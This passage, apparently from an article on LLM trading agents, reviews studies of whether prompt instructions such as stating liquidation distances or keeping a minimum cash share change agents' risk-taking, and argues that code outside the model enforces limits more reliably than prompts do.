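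Increasing the order in stages helps. Under the square-root rule, an order four times as large should have twice the price impact, so a much larger rise in impact is a reason to stop. But the agent still can't learn from smaller orders how others will respond to the full one. For instance, a fund may tolerate a small rapid trader and ban a large one. Also, if hundreds of copies of the same agent run a small test at the same moment, their orders add up to a large one.

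### Stating a risk without reducing it

Once a gain has passed these tests, the builder still has to make the agent respect a limit on how much it risks. Barton and colleagues tried to do this by instructing agents to calculate and state their liquidation distance, the price move that would trigger liquidation, before opening a position. For a purchase at five times leverage, that is a fall of about 20 percent.

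Agents stated the distance in 45 percent of the turns in which they opened a position, but they chose the same position sizes as agents that didn't. Of the positions with a stated distance, 5.8 percent ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2 percent of the others. Barton and colleagues suggest that agents planning aggressive trades were more likely to mention the distance, so this difference doesn't mean that stating it caused liquidations. The unchanged position sizes are better evidence than the liquidation rates that the instruction failed.

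The group compared the agents' own exits with a mechanical rule, a fixed bracket that sells after a loss of 2 percent or a gain of 4 percent. The bracket did more, improving the average result by 39.0 basis points per position, with an interval from 21.3 to 56.5. It saved an average of 717 basis points on the 205 positions that had ended in liquidation, which accounts for 23 of the 39 points when spread over all 6,400 positions. The other 16 came from smaller improvements on the rest.

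None of the 16 exit policies the group tested was profitable. The best returned −9.5 basis points per position, with an interval from −25.1 to +8.2. A round trip costs 11 basis points in fees, so if the −9.5 includes fees, it is about what an agent with no edge would lose. Better exits can limit losses on bad positions, but the agent still needs a separate reason to open a position.

The simulated 39 points may be too high or too low. In a real crash, a stop-loss order can sell far below its trigger price, which would reduce the benefit. But the simulator liquidates positions about twice as late as the real exchange would, and earlier liquidations would make the bracket more valuable.

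### A cash rule that worked

Wang's experiments with rta-bench-1 seem to contradict the finding that instructions fail. One variant of the prompt told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30 percent of its money in cash whenever the software rated the market as uncertain or risk-off (meaning investors are avoiding risk). The model traded nine stocks and index funds in three periods, with two random seeds for each. The share of its money in stocks was on average 30.3 percentage points lower than in matching runs without the rule, and it was lower in all six pairs. If the rule had no effect, six changes in the same direction would occur about 3 percent of the time.

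The largest fall from a peak also shrank by 9.4 points. The effect on returns was unclear, with an average of −5.6 points and an interval from −19.4 to +4.5. None of the rules in this study improved the agent's choice of stocks. So both groups found ways to change how much risk their agents took, but not ways to give them a trading advantage.

### Why one instruction worked and the other didn't

The cash rule specified what the agent should hold. The liquidation instruction applied only to what the agent wrote, so an agent could obey it perfectly without changing any trades. The DX fleet's data support this explanation. When users named a specific leverage in their instructions, the agents' actual leverage followed it closely, with a rank correlation of 0.84.

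Users had also already set a risk level for the DX agents. That setting was the main influence on leverage, and stating a liquidation distance didn't change it. The standard prompt in rta-bench-1 gave no trading style, so there was little other guidance to conflict with the cash rule. The two studies also used mostly different models, and neither tested both kinds of instruction on the same agents. A direct test would be to tell DX agents to keep every position small enough to survive a 30 percent fall.

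Agents may do more than a rule requires. In another of Wang's variants, the prompt told the agent to keep at least 30 percent in cash at all times. Even an agent with all its money in stocks could comply by cutting its holdings by 30 percentage points, but the average cut was 36.7. The agent seems to have treated the minimum as a sign to be cautious in general.

*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes similar problems found while preparing the first fleet. Agents read "allocate up to 33%" as a target of 33 percent. Minimum rates for holding back, meant as loose guidance, led agents on the highest activity setting to trade less often than those on the middle one. Moving a sentence about the 2.3 percent fee from the prompt's eighth paragraph to its first raised the share of agents' written reasoning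 that mentioned fees from 3 to 74 percent. Prompts can therefore have large effects on behavior that are hard to predict without testing.

An enforced limit works regardless of how the agent interprets it. In the first fleet, software outside the model rejected any trade that exceeded the maximum size or the allowed slippage. Enforcement matters most for rare, expensive mistakes. In the second fleet, only 3.2 percent of positions ended in liquidation, but they accounted for 74 percent of gross losses, so an instruction that agents follow 97 percent of the time could still leave most of those losses in place. It is reasonable to use the prompt for preferences, such as how much cash to hold in a volatile market, and code to prevent losses the owner can't accept.

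The code needs testing as well. In one 48-hour period, 24 of 35 new positions in the second fleet opened without their protective stop, because the software had reached a limit on the number of triggers and didn't try again. Barton and colleagues recommend placing the trade and its stop as a single order, so that neither can go through without the other.
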